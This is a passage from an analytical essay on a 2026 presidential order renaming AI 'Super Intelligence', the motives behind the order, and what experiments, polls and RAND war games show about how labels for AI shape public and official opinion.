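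Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence from the following year. He made an exception for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". His usage is closer to the older meaning than Trump's definition is, though it would let Congress apply the term to models just short of superintelligence. Lieu cannot commit other members, but Kratsios's definition will have no legal force unless Congress writes the new term into federal law. China has declined to adopt the name.

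Several technology executives accepted the term more readily. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company, SpaceXSI. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended the term and Trump's reasons for it in an interview on 14 October. Zuckerberg used it on the earnings call, a small step for him because Meta already had a laboratory with "Superintelligence" in its name.

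The order applies only to the executive branch, so none of these executives had to change anything. Their companies have reasons to please the president, who can influence chip exports, data-centre permits and government contracts. The name also has commercial appeal because it makes an ordinary product sound extraordinary. These motives are hard to tell apart, but Musk and Zuckerberg could act on either without changing a product or a safety policy.

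### Why Trump wanted the name

Trump has justified the name by its accuracy, calling "super" a "much more accurate term" on 4 December. But he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. Guy Zidkia, the founder of mylo AI, told Giella that the word reflects a change already under way from specialised programs to more versatile systems.

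This argument has some merit for the best models of 2026, which can do things that few people can. It fails as a defence of the order, whose definition includes even the simplest programs. Trump's objection to "artificial" also assumes that the word means fake, as in an artificial flower. It can instead mean made by people, as in artificial light, so McCarthy's term is compatible with a machine that really thinks. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a better case when it argues that the old name implies a mere copy of human thought, although a reader could just as easily take "artificial intelligence" to mean a different kind of intelligence.

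Promotion is a more convincing explanation. Trump told the UN that the new name "sounds much better", and the order refers to "limitless opportunities" for Americans. Hendrix connects the campaign with Trump's wish to project dominance, and notes that official policy is to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" leadership in technology. The alternatives Trump considered support this reading. "Genius", "supreme", "superior" and "extreme" all make software sound impressive, though they have little in common as descriptions of how it works.

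Trump might also have meant the new name to deflect calls for regulation. Walker reports that he pushed it amid protests over data centres, fears about jobs and new warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. His advisers had told him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. In the speech introducing the name, he compared predictions of disaster to a "hoax" and said he would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

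The industry accord fits this account. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives attended a White House summit on 29 September and signed an accord separate from the order. Trump posted two pages titled "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence", signed by him and six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. These pages were presumably the accord, since company executives do not sign executive orders. Amodei's signature is a little surprising, given his complaints about the hype around "AGI". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord was voluntary and that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

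The administration presented the new name and its alternative to regulation on the same day. But it could have signed the same accord about "artificial intelligence", and Trump was rejecting regulation openly, without needing a euphemism. His dislike of "artificial" dates from July 2025, more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, so the protests and the approaching elections do not explain where the idea came from, though they may explain why he returned to the subject when he did.

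Some critics see the name mainly as a test of loyalty. A Bluesky user quoted by Hendrix complained that Mullin seemed more worried about the president's reaction than about the grounded planes. Trump has encouraged this view. He called anyone who still uses the term "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and he had told the UN that the renaming was a way to find out whether he had any power. He had earlier ordered agencies to use the names "Gulf of America" and "Department of War", which also let him see who complied. This motive explains the order's refusal to "acknowledge" the old term, which adds nothing to accuracy or promotion. It explains less well why he chose this particular name, since any new name could have tested loyalty.

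There is also little sign that Trump meant to take the word "superintelligence" away from the campaigners who want a ban. He offered his followers the alternative "Superior Intelligence", which would have flattered the technology just as well and kept the abbreviation "SI" without giving "superintelligence" a second meaning. He would have had little reason to offer it if he had wanted to weaken the campaign.

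## What experiments and polls show about the effect of the words

Testing whether a word changes opinion requires changing only the word. Experiments do this by giving randomly chosen groups the same text with different terms, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the terms. Polls normally use one term for everyone, so they can't show how the same people would have answered with a different term. Exercises with officials come closer to real decisions, but the players usually bring their own definitions and other beliefs about technology and foreign policy.

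Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares "AGI", "superintelligence", "frontier AI" or "Super Intelligence" in otherwise identical text. The evidence on those terms comes from polls and exercises, while the experiments cover older, plainer words.

### Algorithm, computer program or artificial intelligence

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with mostly British participants. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", without further description. On a five-point scale, people rated artificial intelligence as less controllable than a computer program (3.52 against 3.91) and more human-like (2.39 against 1.76), but about equally competent. The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in answers about control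 and 44% in how familiar the technology seemed.

The term used for the technology made no significant difference when people judged whether it would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the technology with a person masked any effect of the term, because every term then meant "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. Some read that he was assigned a machine component to check, and others that his performance was judged from recordings of his calls with customers. The decision-maker was called "a manager" or one of six technical terms, and the rest of the text stayed the same. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale for the manager and four of the terms.

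| Decision-maker | Fairness, judging work | Trust, judging work | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |

When the system judged an employee's work, people trusted an "algorithm" 0.58 points more than "artificial intelligence". That is roughly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence", but a "computer program" barely more. When the system assigned maintenance work, people trusted the statistical model least. The terms had no apparent effect on answers to seven separate questions about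 whether the procedure was just.

A word can change trust noticeably when people know little else about a system, but no word in the study sounded better or worse in every setting. The system's task mattered more than its name. People trusted "artificial intelligence" about 2.5 points more to assign work than to judge it.

In an American survey described in *General attitudes toward AI*, researchers asked people whether they agreed that AI, robots, or both needed careful management, and randomly varied the term. The survey's *Appendix C* reports that the term did not change the answers. But an overwhelming majority agreed, which left little room for any word to raise agreement.

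Other studies have changed more than the label. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect by themselves. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found more concern about "sentient AIs" than about "all AIs" in separate surveys, but "sentient" adds the ability to feel, so it describes a different thing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to a test of wording. Its participants answered questions before and after reading packets of news and technical information. The experiment varied whether the language likened AI systems to people, but it did not vary the name of the technology.

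### Existential risk and concern about present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit argued that attention to "frontier AI" and extinction crowded out the harms AI was already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether this happens to individual readers. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short lead text. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

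The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | February, 3,000 Americans | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

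The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Both increases in the first row remained significant after the correction, but in the other rows only the February increase did. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

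This is good evidence that people who hear about extinction don't stop caring about bias or jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about governments. Participants rated each risk separately and could worry about all of them, whereas a two-day summit has a limited agenda and a ministry has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and divide funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The headlines were also about entirely different stories, so the results cannot show the effect of the word "frontier".

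Some campaigners have the opposite concern, that warnings of extinction do not move people enough. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that public concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The paper comes from campaign organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in getting the answer right, but also in finding a message that works.

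### Polls about "AI"

Polls that use the same word can produce different results. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people how they felt about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing", and 57% thought it was too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, in which 64% chose "too fast". Another 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

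Opinion may have hardened over those six months, but the answer options alone could explain the gap. Blue Rose let people answer "not sure", and 15% did. If they are excluded, the share answering "too fast" rises to 67%, slightly above AP-NORC's figure.

Respondents may also have different technologies in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", and Americans split almost evenly on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Pew found far more Americans concerned about AI than excited by it. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they were not all judging the same "AI". This may partly explain why the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported "mixed views" of AI's risks and benefits in its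 October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults.

### Polls about superintelligence

Pollsters who ask about more advanced systems usually describe them first. The most detailed example is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It used the terms "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI". The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says that people often call such systems AGI and superintelligence. The institute published the summary three days before the statement calling for a ban.

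The same respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI could "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and 30% thought nobody should ever develop it. The shares rise to 56% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI if they include respondents who would allow development only after proof that the system was safe and controllable.

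This is the closest any of these polls comes to comparing AGI with superintelligence, but the two descriptions differed in more than the label and the level of ability. Respondents read that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI also included a warning that such systems might follow expert-level ones within months or even weeks. Any of these differences could explain the extra opposition.

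Three polls in 2026 asked about similar systems:

- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It presented statements for people to agree or disagree with, a format that tends to produce more agreement than a neutral question.
- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about the Sanders–Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams.
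- Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. As Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports, it defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It also found that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such AI.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
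|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Pace of "artificial intelligence (AI)" | 57% too fast |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of "AI" in the United States | 64% too fast |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether to develop "Superhuman AI" | 64% never, or only once proven safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether companies should hold off building "smarter-than-human AI" | 82% agree |
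| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI and banning "superintelligent" programs | 68% support |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building "superintelligent AI" | 58% oppose |

The AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette polls asked different questions, so comparing their figures doesn't show that "superintelligent AI" worries people slightly less than "AI". One poll asked about speed and the other about whether companies should build something at all. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to forbid any of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

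The four results on smarter-than-human systems range from 58% to 82%, a wider gap than between the two polls about "AI". The proposals, samples, dates and answer options all differed. Within the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's framing. Because of these other influences, comparing one poll with another can't isolate the effect of a word.

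### Could "Super Intelligence" change opinion?

AP-NORC finished interviewing for its poll on 28 September 2026, the day before Trump ordered the government to rename AI, but some respondents may already have heard the new name in his speech to the United Nations.

In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called it "wishful thinking" to expect a name that misdescribes the technology to turn public sentiment around. He argued that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, pointed out that the name suggests going beyond human intelligence rather than simulating it.

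Dubé's prediction is plausible, because the public's worries about jobs and data centres do not depend on the word "artificial". But it is an expert's judgement, and the opposite could happen. "Super" is a cheerful word in everyday speech, and people who see it on every customer-service page might soon stop noticing it. Who promotes the name may matter more than either effect. AP-NORC found that only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, so many people could dislike "Super Intelligence" because it is his term. An industry lobbyist quoted by eNCA expected companies to use the term mainly when dealing with the administration. If so, much of the public might rarely see it.

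Comparing polls from before and after the order would not settle the question, even if the pollster kept everything else the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Its summer follow-up, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, found those views essentially unchanged, while opposition to a nearby data centre had risen from 49% to 61%. These results are a useful baseline, but an election, a hacking incident or a wave of layoffs could shift the next set of answers, whatever people called the technology.

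### War games with officials

The best evidence about policymakers comes from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players deal with an imaginary crisis and advise the president on a response. Girven, who works on the project, describes 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, or about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, for which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists were recruited.

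*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise that bears most directly on the word AGI. In six runs, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reported passing a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked for government support.

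The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

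Forecasts for advanced AI can differ by decades depending on the definition used. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the two milestones, since automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But even with the same definition, framing the question differently could move the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

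Even so, the exercises do not prove that players' definitions of AGI caused their advice, because RAND did not assign the definitions at random. A player who already distrusted China may have wanted an aggressive response from the start and chosen a definition that justified it. Every player also heard the same term, so the exercises can show that players interpreted "AGI" differently, but not how their advice would have changed if the term in the intelligence reports had been "frontier AI".

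### Millions of articles and posts

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by the meaning of their words, read the most typical texts in each group, and interviewed 57 people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

Researchers found three main debates, over whether AI follows rules its designers write or develops abilities of its own as it grows, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down. People who use the same term can take either side in these debates. Someone who talks about "frontier AI" can regard it as a tool or as a mind, and can want more of it or less.

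The paper also describes earlier work. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its use in fields such as healthcare. Gilardi and colleagues sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and a call to accelerate.

Such studies can reliably show what people say, how often they say it and when that changed, but they can't separate a word's influence from that of the events that led people to use it. If articles about "superintelligence" mention extinction more often than articles about "AI", the word may have suggested the danger to the writers, or writers already worried about extinction may have chosen the word.

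### An experiment with four labels

A fairly simple experiment could answer the question for the general public. Everyone would read the same description:

"Companies are building [label]. These computer systems can write software, analyse documents and work on an office task for several days with little supervision. They sometimes make serious mistakes, and their developers cannot always explain why."

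The label, assigned at random, would be "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence", "frontier AI" or "Super Intelligence". The description does not compare the systems with people, because a phrase such as "smarter than any human" would fit one label much better than the others.

All four groups would then answer the same questions about "this technology", without seeing the label again. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has suitable questions, with seven-point scales, on whether AI is "an opportunity or a risk to human society" and whether it requires regulation. Funding would need two questions, one about public money for building the technology and one about public money for making it safe, because an impressive-sounding label might raise support for the first and a frightening one might raise support for the second. At the end, participants would pick the label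 they had seen from a list, as in Langer's experiments, to check that they had noticed it.

The sample would have to be large, because the effect of a single word could be small. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 1,200 people per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between "artificial intelligence" and any one of the other three labels, after correcting for the three comparisons. The four labels would therefore require about 4,800 people, the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Researchers could also add the questions to an existing survey. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), for example, already divides respondents between two forms at random.

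Testing the labels on officials would be much harder. If RAND had divided its 52 runs equally among the four labels, each would have had 13. Because players in the same run influence one another, each run would count as little more than one observation, and only a very large effect would be detectable.
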